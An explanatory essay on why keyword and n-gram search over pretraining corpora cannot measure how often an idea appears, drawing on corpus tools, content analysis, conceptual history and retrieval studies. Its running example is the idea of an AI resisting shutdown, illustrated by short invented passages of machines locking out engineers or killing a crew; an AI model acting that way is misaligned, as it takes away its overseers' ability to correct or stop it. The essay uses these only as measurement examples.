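# Why lexical search cannot measure how often an idea, attitude or narrative appears in a corpus

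## What a text search counts and what people want it to measure

Lexical search finds text by matching characters or words. The query may be a keyword, a phrase, a pattern such as the shape of an email address, or a list of terms. Researchers who study language models rely on it because the text used to train them is far too large for anyone to read, and a search engine can count a phrase in trillions of words in a fraction of a second. But researchers often want to know how common an idea, an attitude or a kind of story is. A phrase count measures this only if the phrase and the idea reliably occur together. In the 1940s, when social scientists counted words in newspapers by hand, they were already arguing over whether that was true.

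### Corpora, documents and tokens

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text on which developers first train a language model to predict the next token. Much of it comes from web pages, and developers often add books, scientific papers and computer code. Each page, book or file is a document, and documents vary widely in length. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) surveyed ten corpora and found thousands of documents that contained only blank space, and one, an encyclopedia of the social sciences, with more than 28 million tokens.

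Language models read text in tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, do so differently, so even the length of a corpus depends on which one is used. RedPajama, an open corpus that reproduces the recipe for the training data of Meta's LLaMA model, has about 930 million documents. Elazar and colleagues counted 1.02 trillion tokens in it. With the tokenizer of a later model, Llama 2, the count is 1.39 trillion.

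An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Counted in words, "shut down" is a 2-gram and "refused to shut down" is a 4-gram.

### How exact search works

Reading a whole corpus afresh for every query would take far too long, so search tools build an index first. The best-known tool for pretraining corpora, which Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, introduced, uses a structure called a suffix array. A five-word text is enough to show how it works: "the robot and the engineer". A suffix is everything from a given word to the end, so this text has five suffixes. Sort them alphabetically and note where each one starts:

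| Rank | Suffix | Starts at word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | and the engineer | 3 |
| 2 | engineer | 5 |
| 3 | robot and the engineer | 2 |
| 4 | the engineer | 4 |
| 5 | the robot and the engineer | 1 |

The last column (3, 5, 2, 4, 1) is the suffix array. Wherever a phrase occurs, some suffix begins with it, and alphabetical order puts all suffixes with the same beginning side by side. To count "the", the program finds the first entry that begins with "the", at rank 4, and the last, at rank 5, which gives a count of two. Only the entry at rank 4 begins with "the engineer", so that count is one. The program finds each edge of a block by checking the middle entry of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain the edge, and repeating. In a list of a trillion entries, this takes about forty halvings per edge.

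Infini-gram uses the same procedure but sorts token numbers instead of words. Liu and colleagues indexed four open corpora with a combined 5 trillion tokens in about 6 billion documents, an average of 857 tokens per document. The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token itself and 5 for the pointer in the suffix array. On RedPajama, a count takes under 20 milliseconds on average, whether the phrase has one token or a thousand. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a successor that works on raw bytes and compresses the index to 44% of the size of the text. It is slower, but it let them index 46 terabytes.

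Elazar and colleagues built their toolkit on two functions, count and search. The count function processes an entire corpus by dividing it among many processors and adding up their tallies. Some tallies, such as one of every distinct ten-token sequence, would overflow the computer's memory, so the program stores a short number (a hash) in place of each sequence, although two sequences will occasionally share the same hash. The search function uses Elasticsearch, a search engine that works like the index at the back of a book, listing the documents that contain each word. It can therefore return both the documents that contain a phrase and the number of them.

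These counts are exact for the string searched, but that string may not be the one the user had in mind. Infini-gram converts a query into tokens before it searches. The query "a" therefore returns the count of the token for "a" at the start of a word, not of the letter, according to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation. A capital letter or a leading space also changes the tokens and so the count. To get the frequencies of medical terms for *Counting Clues*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) had to query most terms in four versions, lower-case and capitalized, each with and without a leading space. Infini-gram mini, the byte-level successor, has no token boundaries, but its queries are still case-sensitive, according to its own *API Endpoint* documentation.

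For two terms joined by AND, infini-gram by default counts only places where they occur within 100 tokens of each other, and if a term is very common, it checks only a sample of documents. The joint count for two ordinary words, such as "birds" and "oil", can therefore be zero. The basic search counts occurrences rather than documents. "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, and one long page about the university could contain dozens of those occurrences.

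### What exact counts answer well

Users who know these quirks can work around them, and string counts are the right tool for some questions, such as whether a particular passage occurs in a corpus word for word. Xu and colleagues used their index to check whether the questions in standard AI tests had leaked into web text, which would let a model score well from memory. They cut each test entry into overlapping strings of 50 characters and classed the entry as contaminated if at least 80% of the strings occurred in the corpus. When they searched DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte corpus of filtered web pages, they found that 40.1% of the entries they checked from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, were contaminated, as were 27.7% of those from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Only 1% to 3% of the hits were false alarms, mostly very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which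 appeared in unrelated dialogue. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss copies with small changes to the text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) uses the same kind of lookup to find stretches of a model's answer that occur verbatim in its training data.

Exact search also suits names, because a name is a string. In a trillion-token corpus, Liu and colleagues found the words "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" 42 times, and the next word was always "Approach", which completes the title of a textbook. Such counts can be surprisingly informative. Jia and colleagues took 719 medical exam questions, each with five possible diagnoses, and ranked the diagnoses only by how often each one occurred near the patient's symptoms in a pretraining corpus. The top-ranked diagnosis was correct for 46.7% of the questions, compared with 44.1% for the answers of OLMo Instruct 7B, a language model trained on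 that corpus.

Finding duplicates is a third good use. Elazar and colleagues compared hashes of whole documents and found that about half of the documents in RedPajama are duplicates. In another corpus, OSCAR, one notice telling visitors to register before logging in appears 1.8 million times. Duplicates matter when counting phrases because one widely copied page can add more to a count than thousands of independent authors.

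### From strings to ideas

Elazar and colleagues give a broader reason to examine corpora, which is that developers train models on them "without knowing what ideas, topics, toxicity, or personal information they contain". Of these, personal information comes closest to having a fixed form, and toxicity lacks one. A trained classifier found toxic language in between 1% and 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus. A fixed taxonomy found it in between 0.01% and 16.6%, so the highest rates are nearly equal but the lowest differ a hundredfold.

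An idea is harder still. Take the idea that an AI resists being shut down, which is common in science fiction and in writing about AI risk. A natural query asks for documents that contain both "AI" and "shut down". It finds this invented passage:

> The AI refused to be shut down and locked the engineers out of the control room.

It misses this one:

> Marta reached for the master switch. The ship's voice sealed the door behind her. "Not tonight," it said.

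Most readers would say both passages contain the idea, but the second has neither search term. A tool that also accepts similar words, such as *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), would probably miss it too, since no phrase in the passage is a near-synonym of "shut down". The query can also match text that doesn't express the idea, such as a news item about a council that shut down its AI pilot scheme.

A toy corpus of ten documents shows how to measure such errors. Suppose a careful reader has read all ten and decided which ones express the idea.

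| Document | Expresses the idea | Query matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Story: the AI refuses to be shut down | yes | yes |
| 2. Story: the ship's voice seals the door | yes | no |
| 3. News: a council shut down its AI pilot scheme | no | yes |
| 4. Essay: an AI would fight any attempt to shut down its servers | yes | yes |
| 5. Film review: the computer kills the crew before they can disconnect it | yes | no |
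| 6. Forum post: any machine with a goal has a reason to keep itself running | yes | no |
| 7. Bread recipe | no | no |
| 8. Football report | no | no |
| 9. Apartment lease | no | no |
| 10. Complaint: "my smart speaker refuses to turn off" | no | no |

Prevalence is the true share of documents that have the content, here five in ten, or 50%. The flagged rate is the share of documents that the query matches, three in ten, or 30%. Precision is the share of matched documents that have the content, two in three, or 67%. Recall is the share the query matches among documents that have the content, two in five, or 40%.

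The flagged rate is the only one of these numbers that a search engine reports, and it can match the prevalence by coincidence. If the query had also matched the recipe and the lease, the flagged rate would have risen to 50%, the same as the prevalence, while precision would have fallen to 40%. Estimating prevalence from the flagged rate requires knowing the rates of both false positives and false negatives.

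Precision is easier to check than recall, because a researcher need only read a sample of the matches. Elazar and colleagues checked their search patterns for personal information by reading 100 random matches of each kind. Their pattern for email addresses was right 99% of the time in the web corpus C4 and 43% of the time in the Pile, a corpus of mixed sources. For phone numbers, precision ranged from 7% in a collection of image captions to 100% in a corpus of scientific papers. A search that works well in one corpus may therefore fail in another, even when the target has a standard format. Recall is harder to check because it depends on documents that the query did not return, and a large corpus may contain billions of those.

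Both measures also depend on the reader's judgments being correct, and readers differ. Suppose a second person labels the ten documents independently, rejects the forum post because it describes a motive without any resistance, and counts the stubborn speaker. The two readers now agree on eight of the ten documents. Each said "yes" to half the documents, so random labeling at that rate would produce a match half the time. Annotator agreement is agreement beyond this chance level. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement gained over chance by the maximum possible gain, which here gives (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 no better than chance.

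### Manifest and latent content

Researchers in content analysis, the branch of social science that sorts and counts what texts contain, met the same difficulty long before they used computers. The field's first general textbook, by Bernard Berelson in 1952, defined it as the "objective, systematic, and quantitative description of the manifest content of communication". Manifest content is what a text states explicitly, as opposed to latent content, which a reader has to infer, such as an unstated attitude or an implied threat.

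The founders of content analysis knew about latent content and deliberately left it out. Franzosi recounts in *Content Analysis* that Harold Lasswell, who led much of the early work, objected to coding latent meanings because he considered it already a form of interpretation. He and his colleagues also worried that other analysts might not reach the same results, and they advised coding only manifest content as one way to raise agreement.

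Siegfried Kracauer argued in 1952 that quantitative analysis oversimplified complex communications for the sake of reliability. Alexander George had already argued that analysis without counting frequencies sometimes gave more accurate information. Franzosi gives the example of a judge who listens to hours of testimony for a single "I did it". Later definitions of content analysis, such as Klaus Krippendorff's in 1980, emphasized drawing valid inferences from a text to its context.

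Computers sharpened the dispute. The General Inquirer, a program from the 1960s, counted words using a dictionary that assigned each one to a category, and many later programs followed its design. Michael Laver and John Garry, who used the approach on party manifestos, conceded that a computer takes words out of context and puts some in the wrong category, but held that the gain in reliability more than made up for it. They may well be right about broad policy positions in long manifestos, where stray errors can cancel out. The gain seems less worthwhile for an idea that depends on who does what to whom. A program that matches "AI" and "shut down" will make the same mistake every time by returning the council's pilot scheme. Louis Gottschalk, who used content analysis in psychiatry, complained that single-word and single-phrase methods "fail to identify who did or felt what about whom", which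 is the relation that defines the shutdown idea.

Keyword search is also narrower than Berelson's manifest content. His coders read sentences, and any of them would have marked the film review in the toy corpus, which states outright that a computer kills people to stop them from disconnecting it. The query misses that review only because its author used other words. It misses the story of the ship because no sentence there states that the machine is resisting anything. The reader has to infer the resistance from a locked door and two words of dialogue.

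## When an idea is present in a text

In the toy corpus, a careful reader had already decided which of the ten documents express the idea that an AI resists being shut down. For a real corpus, somebody has to write down the rule this reader applied. Until then, the idea has no true frequency to compare with the search results. The rule must specify what counts as the same idea, what counts as its presence in a text, and which unit to count. Changing any of these can multiply the resulting frequency, even if nobody misreads a text.

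### Documents, sentences and tokens

The measured frequency of an idea depends on the unit of text counted, even when the corpus stays the same. Suppose a corpus has ten documents. One is a 100,000-word novel with a 1,000-word scene in which a computer fights off the engineer who wants to disconnect it. Another is a 1,000-word essay entirely about machines that resist shutdown. The other eight are 500-word news reports on unrelated subjects.

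| What is counted | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that contain the idea | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Words in the passages that express it | 2,000 of 105,000 | 1.9% |
| Words in documents that contain it | 101,000 of 105,000 | 96% |

All three figures are correct. The number of documents, after removing copies, is the right count for how many authors took up the idea. For training a language model, the share of tokens is probably more useful, because models learn token by token. It is still unclear whether to count the tokens in the scene or in the whole novel, because the scene may change what the rest of the book is about.

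Longer documents are also more likely to contain any given idea. If every decision of a court had 38 paragraphs and discussed negligence in exactly one of them, the prevalence of negligence would be 100% by decision and 2.6% by paragraph.

Very small units cause a different problem. In the story about Marta and the ship, Marta reaches for a switch in the first sentence, a voice seals a door in the second, and the third is a two-word remark. None of these sentences expresses the idea alone, so a sentence-by-sentence count would give zero for a passage that most readers would say contains it.

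### Needing a concept to understand a passage

The most explicit rule for presence comes from *Detecting Large Concept Extensions for Conceptual Analysis* (Chartrand, Cheung and Bouguessa, 2017), part of a project to help philosophers collect every passage in which a concept occurs. Under this rule, a passage expresses a concept if and only if a reader must possess the concept to understand the passage. A text can express the concept MOOSE with the word "moose", with a description such as "massive North American deer", or with a phrase that refers back to the animal, such as "its habitat". It can also express the concept without any such phrase, as in a report of property damage that only a moose could have done.

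The presence of an idea in a text is different from the text's relevance to a query, which is what ordinary search engines look for. A web search for "brother" should put a dictionary definition or an encyclopedia article at the top, because a few informative pages will satisfy the user. A search for the presence of BROTHER should return every text in which the concept plays a part, including texts on genetics and inheritance law and a play that evokes brotherly love without naming it. Only the second kind of search can measure how often a concept appears, because a count must include minor and passing cases as well as central ones.

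The criterion works well for the ship's voice, because a reader with no concept of a machine that can act, or of switching one off, would not understand the scene. It works less well for some of the examples offered in its support. Someone who has never heard of moose can understand "massive North American deer" from the four words alone, so understanding the phrase does not strictly require the concept MOOSE, although the author is plainly writing about moose. Chartrand and colleagues also rightly observe that talk of incarceration means something very different to a reader who lacks the concept of sentencing for a crime, but such a reader would still understand that a man is locked in a cell. Whether SENTENCING is present then depends on how much understanding the rule requires, and from whom.

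Very general concepts pose another difficulty. Nobody can follow a bread recipe without the concepts of time, quantity and cause, and much the same is true of a football report or a lease. Under a literal reading of the criterion, these concepts are present in almost every text. A prevalence near 100% would be accurate but useless for comparing corpora. Chartrand and colleagues seem to have seen the problem, because they count a general concept such as ANIMAL in a passage about a moose only if the concept's properties matter enough to what the passage conveys. This is sensible, but someone has to judge how much importance is enough, and that brings back some of the relevance they had set aside.

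An idea like the one in the shutdown example is more than its component concepts. A reader needs both AI and SHUTTING DOWN to understand the news item about the council's pilot scheme, yet no machine in it resists anything. One natural extension of the criterion is to ask whether a reader who missed the resistance would misunderstand the passage. Such a reader would misunderstand Marta's story but not the council item. They would also misunderstand the sentence "No computer has ever fought off an electrician". By this criterion, an idea is present even when an author mentions it only to reject it, so counting endorsements requires a further rule.

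### An experiment on court decisions

Chartrand and colleagues tested how well a keyword search finds a concept in 5,229 French-language decisions of the Quebec Court of Appeal, which they divided into 198,675 paragraphs. They chose legal writing because judges develop their arguments carefully, in a style more familiar to the public than most philosophers' style.

The human labels came from two steps. First, 25 participants recruited through CrowdFlower, a site for paid online tasks, read 105 paragraphs and listed five concepts that each paragraph expressed. A concept missing from a list might still be present, since the participant may have already listed five others. In the second step, participants therefore rated six given concepts per paragraph on a scale from 1 (absent) to 4 (present), and any rating above 1 counted as presence. After low-quality work was removed, this step produced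 5,256 ratings from 37 people. Legal experts followed a similar procedure on a smaller scale, and four of them rated 412 pairs of a concept and a paragraph.

The keyword method marks a concept as present if the paragraph contains its word. The alternatives used topic models, which learn from a corpus which words tend to occur together. A topic is a list of words with a probability for each. A "family dinner" topic would make "table", "mother" and "brother" likely and "mitochondria" unlikely. The model represents every paragraph as a mixture of topics. To find the concept BROTHER, the program looks up the topics in which the word "brother" is prominent and returns all paragraphs that contain those topics, even those without the word. Chartrand and colleagues trained models of 150 topics with two algorithms, online learning and Gibbs sampling, and tried several rules for linking a word to its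 topics.

| Method | Recall, lay labels | Precision, lay labels | Recall, expert labels | Precision, expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 3% | 56% | 1% | 100% |
| Online: topic that makes the word most probable | 6% | 63% | 3% | 67% |
| Online: topic in which the word ranks highest | 7% | 51% | 3% | 50% |
| Online: all topics with the word in their top 30 | 18% | 60% | 15% | 61% |
| Gibbs: topic that makes the word most probable | 5% | 55% | 5% | 50% |
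| Gibbs: topic in which the word ranks highest | 0% | 60% | 3% | 50% |
| Gibbs: all topics with the word in their top 30 | 1% | 64% | 1% | 25% |
| Gibbs: all topics assigned to the word at least once | 8% | 65% | 12% | 53% |

Keyword search found almost none of the passages in which people saw the concept. The best topic method found several times as many but still missed more than four in five. The keyword had perfect precision against the expert labels, but this is based on only a handful of matches.

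The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. In the rating step, Chartrand and colleagues found that a one-word label was itself a word in the paragraph 75% of the time for lay participants and 24% of the time for experts. A keyword search should find a concept whose word is in the paragraph, so these rates are hard to reconcile with a recall of 3% and 1%, and the paper does not explain the gap. The labelers were also instructed to judge whether a concept contributed to the paragraph's meaning, which is a looser test than whether a reader needs the concept to understand the paragraph.

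The labelers also disagreed about presence. Lay participants and experts judged 62 of the same pairs. The experts marked the concept as present in 56 (90%) and the lay participants in 34 (55%), so the measured prevalence depends heavily on who reads the text. Part of this difference may be because the experts were told to mark a concept as absent only if it was definitely absent. The two groups agreed on 36 pairs (58%), which gives a Cohen's kappa of only 0.09. Chartrand and colleagues instead used Gwet's AC1, which is better suited to data in which one answer dominates, and got 0.30.

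Chartrand and Bouguessa (2019) followed up on the same decisions in *Mixing syntagmatic and paradigmatic information for concept detection*, using a topic model that groups words of similar meaning. They scored each method by its correlation with the human labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The keyword scored 0.14 with both groups of labelers, and the two best new methods scored between 0.45 and 0.48. On the 130 pairs that both groups had judged, their labels correlated at only 0.32. Better software can't do much about this disagreement, which reflects different views of what counts as presence.

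Neither study can show how common any concept is in the court's decisions. Chartrand and Bouguessa selected the pairs so that labelers would answer "present" about half the time. This made the labels useful for comparing methods, but the pairs are not a random sample of the corpus.

Keywords did better on multi-word phrases, scoring 0.33 with lay participants and 0.20 with experts. Many of these phrases were legal terms such as "témoignage d'expert" (expert testimony). Lawyers try to use one fixed expression for each technical concept, because a different wording might be interpreted differently. Such concepts are also hard to use without naming them. Most ideas have no profession that standardizes their wording.

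### Words and concepts in the history of ideas

Historians of political thought have argued for decades about the gap between words and ideas, usually without counting anything. Quentin Skinner (2005), in *Язык и политические изменения*, the Russian translation of a 1989 essay, gives the example of Milton, who clearly thought it important for a poet to be original, since he announces at the start of *Paradise Lost* that he will take on matters nobody has yet attempted in prose or verse. A search for "originality" in his works could not show this, because the word entered English about a century after his death. Skinner concludes that having the word is not necessary for having the concept. He thinks it isn't sufficient either, because a whole community may confidently use a term such as "being" or "infinity" although no coherent concept corresponds to their use of it.

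Sometimes writers have an idea but use our word for it to mean something else. The Levellers, a radical movement in seventeenth-century England, had a concept of active membership in a national political community that excluded foreigners and some inhabitants. We would call this citizenship, but they apparently kept "citizen" for members of civic corporations, according to an essay on words and concepts in Liberty Matters' online discussion *Anachronism* (2019). A search for "citizen" in their pamphlets would return passages about members of these corporations and miss the passages about national membership.

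The example also shows why researchers must decide what counts as the same idea. If citizenship means active membership in a national community, the Levellers had the concept. If the definition adds further features of the modern version, they may not have had it, so the same pamphlets can produce different counts. *Anachronism* warns against grading past writers by how close they came to a modern concept, which a definition based only on present-day examples can easily do.

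The German historian Reinhart Koselleck and his colleagues built a method around the distinction between words and concepts. They used this method, called *Begriffsgeschichte* or conceptual history, in a lexicon of basic political and social concepts published between 1972 and 1992. Hampsher-Monk, Tilmans and van Vree, in *A Comparative Perspective on Conceptual History*, describe its two directions of inquiry. Semasiology starts from a word, such as "liberty", and collects its meanings. Onomasiology starts from a concept and collects all the expressions that people could use for it. Keyword search finds uses of a given word, so at best it supplies material for semasiology. To measure how often an idea appears, a researcher must first list the expressions for it, and that list may have no natural end.

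Even a complete list of search terms would find only what people wrote down. In a volume introduced by Hampsher-Monk and colleagues, Koselleck traces how German writers redefined marriage. An encyclopedia of 1820 celebrated the "love-marriage", a new term for a union justified by the couple's feelings. Koselleck argues that love had a place in earlier marriages too, although the law governing them did not mention it.

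Skinner's deeper objection to this school is that there are no histories of concepts and "there can only be histories of their uses in argument", as quoted in Schmidt (1998), *How Historical Is Begriffsgeschichte?* Schmidt largely shares the worry. His main example is the lexicon's 99-page entry on *Aufklärung* (enlightenment), which sorts typical formulations of the concept but leaves out how the public debate over it began in a Berlin journal. If Skinner is right, a tally of one idea across two centuries adds together uses of it in different disputes as though they were the same thing. Researchers can still count these uses, but they have to argue that the uses express the same idea, because the texts alone don't establish this.

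### Counting words in digitized books

The opposite approach counts words on a huge scale and treats the result as evidence about culture. In 2011 Michel and colleagues released yearly counts of words and phrases from about 4% of all books ever published, calling this kind of research "culturomics". Perc (2012), in *Evolution of the most common English words and phrases over the centuries*, used the data to show that the most common phrases of the sixteenth century soon dropped out of the rankings, while those of the twentieth mostly kept their places. Perc openly sets meaning and grammar aside, which is reasonable for studying how often strings appear over time, but not for studying how often an idea does.

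Word counts from books have problems even as measures of word use. Perc notes that the data for the earliest centuries come from only a few books a year. A collection with one copy of each title gives a best-seller the same weight as a book that nobody bought. If scientific books make up a growing share of the collection, scientific words will become more frequent in it even if no author's habits have changed.

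Careful work can reduce some of these problems. *The Idea of Liberty 1600-1800* searched about 200,000 scanned texts from the eighteenth century and tens of thousands of hand-transcribed texts, mostly from the seventeenth. The software that converted the scanned pages into text gets an estimated 89% of words right. Because a misread word usually turns into nonsense, searches undercount. If errors are independent, the software gets both words of a two-word phrase right only about 79% of the time. The study therefore compared words with each other, assuming that the errors affect them about equally. It also checked for reprints and found that alternate editions made up 3.7% of the scanned texts and duplicates 0.7%.

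In the seventeenth-century texts, "freedom from" was followed by "sin" 339 times and by "bondage" 71 times. For "liberty from", the counts were 57 and 36 respectively. Both phrases were also common with "law", but most of the other frequent nouns differed. Writers spoke of liberty from prison and tyranny, and of freedom from guilt, punishment and pain. These word counts bear on the conceptual question of whether "liberty" and "freedom" stood for one idea or two. A close reading of Hobbes cannot show whether his contemporaries shared his theory of liberty, but the wider archive at least shows how many other people wrote about the subject.

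Skinner himself gives word counts some support. He argues that the surest sign that a group consciously holds a new concept is that it develops a vocabulary for discussing it. Changes in a word's meaning can also reveal a political fight. In the eighteenth century, opponents of the English government called themselves patriots to make their attacks respectable, and for a time "patriot" came to mean a troublemaker. A historian who studied the concept of love of country but not the word "patriot" would miss that episode.

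Another advantage of word counts is that anyone can repeat them. If a researcher defines the shutdown idea as "AI" appearing within 100 tokens of "shut down", others can run the same query on the same corpus and get the same number. The labeling of the Quebec decisions was not nearly as reproducible. But defining the idea this way doesn't make the number a measure of it, so the number should be described as a count of two terms near each other.

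Such a count could still show the trend correctly, though not the level, if the query caught a steady share of the relevant texts each year. The share is least likely to be steady when a vocabulary is new, which is often when people most want to know whether an idea is spreading. A graph of the word "originality" would show nothing in Milton's lifetime and a rise about a century after his death. A reader who took it for a graph of the idea would date the idea to the arrival of the word.

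## The same idea in different words

Even when a language has a standard vocabulary for an idea, authors can paraphrase it, expressing the same content in different words. "The computer fought every attempt to switch it off" paraphrases "The AI resisted shutdown" if the definition of the idea treats a thinking computer as an AI. The two sentences share only the word "the".

An exact search can miss a relevant text because it uses a synonym of the search term. *Information Retrieval* points out that an article about "cars" matches the query "automobiles" no better than an article about elephants does. Small changes of form can also prevent a match, since the string "shut down" does not occur in "shut it down", "shutting down" or "shutdown". A researcher can add all of these to the query, and the practical question is then how many expressions of the idea the longer list will cover.

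### Counting the wordings of one sentence

The query for "AI" and "shut down" did find the invented sentence "The AI refused to be shut down and locked the engineers out of the control room." The author could easily have chosen another expression in at least six places.

| Original | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| the AI | the computer, the machine, the system, the program |
| refused | declined, was unwilling, did not agree, would not consent |
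| shut down | switched off, turned off, powered down, deactivated |
| locked out of | shut out of, kept out of, barred from, excluded from |
| the engineers | the technicians, the operators, the staff, the crew |
| the control room | the control center, the operations room, the operations center, the command center |

Each of the six slots has five options, counting the original expression, so the table yields 5⁶ = 15,625 sentences that describe much the same event. The query for "AI" and "shut down" matches only the 5⁴ = 625 sentences (4%) that keep both expressions. Recall in a real corpus would probably be higher, because authors don't pick expressions at random and these two are among the more common.

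A query can match all 15,625 sentences with only ten terms, by accepting any of the five expressions for the AI together with any of the five for shutting it down. But it misses sentences that use expressions not on these lists. Suppose each list covers 80% of what authors write in its slot, and the choices are independent. A query that specifies two slots then finds 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the sentences, and one that specifies all six finds 26%. Specifying fewer slots raises recall but also matches more unrelated text, as when a query for "machine" and "turned off" matches the instructions for a washing machine.

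Authors also change the structure of a sentence. Putting the locked door before the refusal doubles the count to 31,250. A German author might write "Die KI ließ sich nicht abschalten", which no list of English terms will match. And an author can describe the event without any of the thirty expressions in the table:

> The software would not let anyone pull its plug, and the people who had built it could no longer get to the consoles.

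Someone who has read this sentence can add "software" and "pull its plug" to the lists, but the next author may describe the event in different words.

### How rarely two people choose the same word

How much this matters depends on how much people's wording varies. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) measured this variation in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* because users of most computer programs had to enter the correct word for the object or action they wanted. They collected the words people spontaneously chose in five domains. In one, typists described how to make the corrections marked on a text, and in another, cooks supplied keywords for recipes. In every domain, two people favored the same term less than 20% of the time.

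This figure limits how well even the best single keyword can do. If a share p₁ of people prefer the first term, p₂ the second and so on, two randomly chosen people agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …. This sum is below 0.20, so the square of the most popular term's share must be too, and the share itself must be below √0.20, or about 45%. The best single term would therefore miss more than half of people's choices, and a searcher doesn't know in advance which term is best. Furnas and colleagues estimated that a system that accepts only one designer's favorite word would fail 80% to 90% of the time in many common situations.

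Rich lists of alternative names help by a factor of three to five, according to a passage from the same paper that Durusau quotes on a blog about indexing.

Writing about a recipe is different from naming one, because an author who discusses something for several pages may use three or four names for it, and a search needs to match only one. But Susan Brennan, who ran experiments on how people talk to each other and to computers, found that wording varies a great deal between conversations and little within one, because partners repeat the same terms to mark a shared understanding. If online communities behave like conversations, a search will tend to find most of the relevant documents from some communities and very few from others. A search that doesn't include "pulling the plug" would miss almost all the relevant documents from a forum whose members always use that phrase.

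### Lawyers who thought they had found most of the documents

The figure for agreement between two people counts only one favored term from each, but searchers can usually try several. A well-known experiment, reported in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), let them do so on a database of just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that lawyers were to use in defending a large corporate lawsuit. The search software, IBM's STAIRS, could look for words in the same document, paragraph or sentence, or next to each other, and it let users build a thesaurus to broaden their searches.

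The two principal defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned each request into queries and sent the documents they found to the lawyer who had written it. The lawyer sorted these by relevance and could ask for further searches as often as necessary. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found what was needed, meaning more than 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron then had the lawyers judge samples of documents that the searches had not returned, without telling them which documents came from those samples.

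Blair and Maron measured 40 requests and found an average precision of 79% and an average recall of 20%. At these averages, a search on a topic with 100 relevant documents would return about 25 documents, 20 of them relevant. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one request reached the lawyers' target of 75%. The recall figures are upper limits, because Blair and Maron looked for missed documents only in the parts of the database where they expected to find many.

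Most of the documents that the search returned were relevant, but the lawyers could not see the relevant ones it had missed. To test whether the paralegals were to blame, Blair and Maron had a lawyer repeat five of the searches at the terminal. Average recall on these requests was 15.2% for the lawyer and 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that was not statistically significant. Blair and Maron argue that full-text search fails because it depends on users foreseeing the exact words and phrases that appear in the documents they want, and only in those.

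Gerard Salton, who developed automatic retrieval methods, disputed this gloomy conclusion in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986). He argued that the results were typical of working systems and even good, since three in four retrieved documents were relevant and many users would rather see a few good documents than all of them. This is a fair defense of STAIRS as a search engine, but it doesn't help someone who wants a count, because any relevant documents the search misses are left out of the count.

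The 20% does not directly apply to searching for an idea, because the lawyers judged whether a document was useful for a request, and a document can be useful to a lawsuit without expressing any particular idea. The lasting lesson is that the lawyers overestimated their recall by a factor of almost four, even though they knew the case and could revise their searches freely.

### Thinking of keywords

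The lawyers' difficulty begins with choosing keywords. In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts (2017) asked 43 people, mostly political science undergraduates at a highly selective college, to list keywords that would select Twitter posts about Obamacare, the American health insurance law, and leave out others. The participants had to imagine 10,000 posts containing the word "healthcare" from around the time of the Supreme Court's decision on the law, and they could look at a sample.

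The median participant listed eight keywords. Together, the 43 participants listed 149 different keywords, 66% of which only one person thought of. In a second task, about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, the share was 59%. No two people produced the same list. Yet almost all the words are recognizably related to their subject. "Scotus", "mandate" and "copay" are obviously good candidates once someone has suggested them.

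King and colleagues use a finding from memory research to explain why people miss keywords. One word from a set helps people remember others, but a longer list of cues makes it harder to recall the rest, even though they would recognize those words on sight. If this is right, writing down eight good keywords makes it harder for a researcher to think of a ninth. Training may reduce the problem without removing it. Salton quotes estimates by the retrieval researcher Cyril Cleverdon that two people who build a thesaurus for the same subject may share only 60% of their terms, and that two professional searchers given the same question and database may share only 40% of their results.

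Different keywords also lead to different conclusions. King and colleagues used each of the 43 lists to retrieve posts about the bombing, then scored the posts with a dictionary that rates every word −1 (negative), 0 (neutral) or +1 (positive). The posts were extremely negative on average for some lists, slightly negative for others and fairly positive for a few. Searches for words about the attack retrieved expressions of horror, while searches for words about the city's response retrieved expressions of solidarity.

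Wording often varies with opinion. Supporters of same-sex marriage now often call it "marriage equality", so a search for the older phrase "gay marriage" undercounts them. The same could easily happen with a search for text about shutting down AI. Search terms chosen by someone who reads research papers would find cautious technical arguments, while those chosen by a film fan would find stories about murderous robots. The differences between the two sets of results would reflect who chose the terms more than what is in the corpus.

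People recognize keywords better than they recall them, so King and colleagues built a method in which a computer suggests keywords. The user supplies a reference set of documents about the subject and a larger search set that may contain more. Programs called classifiers learn to tell the two sets apart. Some documents in the search set look so much like the reference set that a classifier puts them there by mistake, and these are more likely to be about the subject. The program then ranks the words that best separate these documents from the rest of the search set. The user adds the good ones to the query and can run the process again.

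In a test on English-language tweets that contained the hashtag "#bostonbombings" or the word "boston", one run of the method without human help suggested "prayforboston", "fbi", "victim" and "terrorist", among others. The test was deliberately easy because it separated posts about a bombing from posts written before it happened. The method should work less well for an idea that people express without distinctive words. For example, the story of Marta and the ship contains "switch", "voice" and "door", but none of these words would separate it from other fiction.

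### Reworded test questions

Language model developers have to deal with paraphrase when they check whether test questions have leaked into their training data. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. In 2023, Yang and colleagues showed that such checks can miss reworded test questions, and that training on these raises a model's score on the originals.

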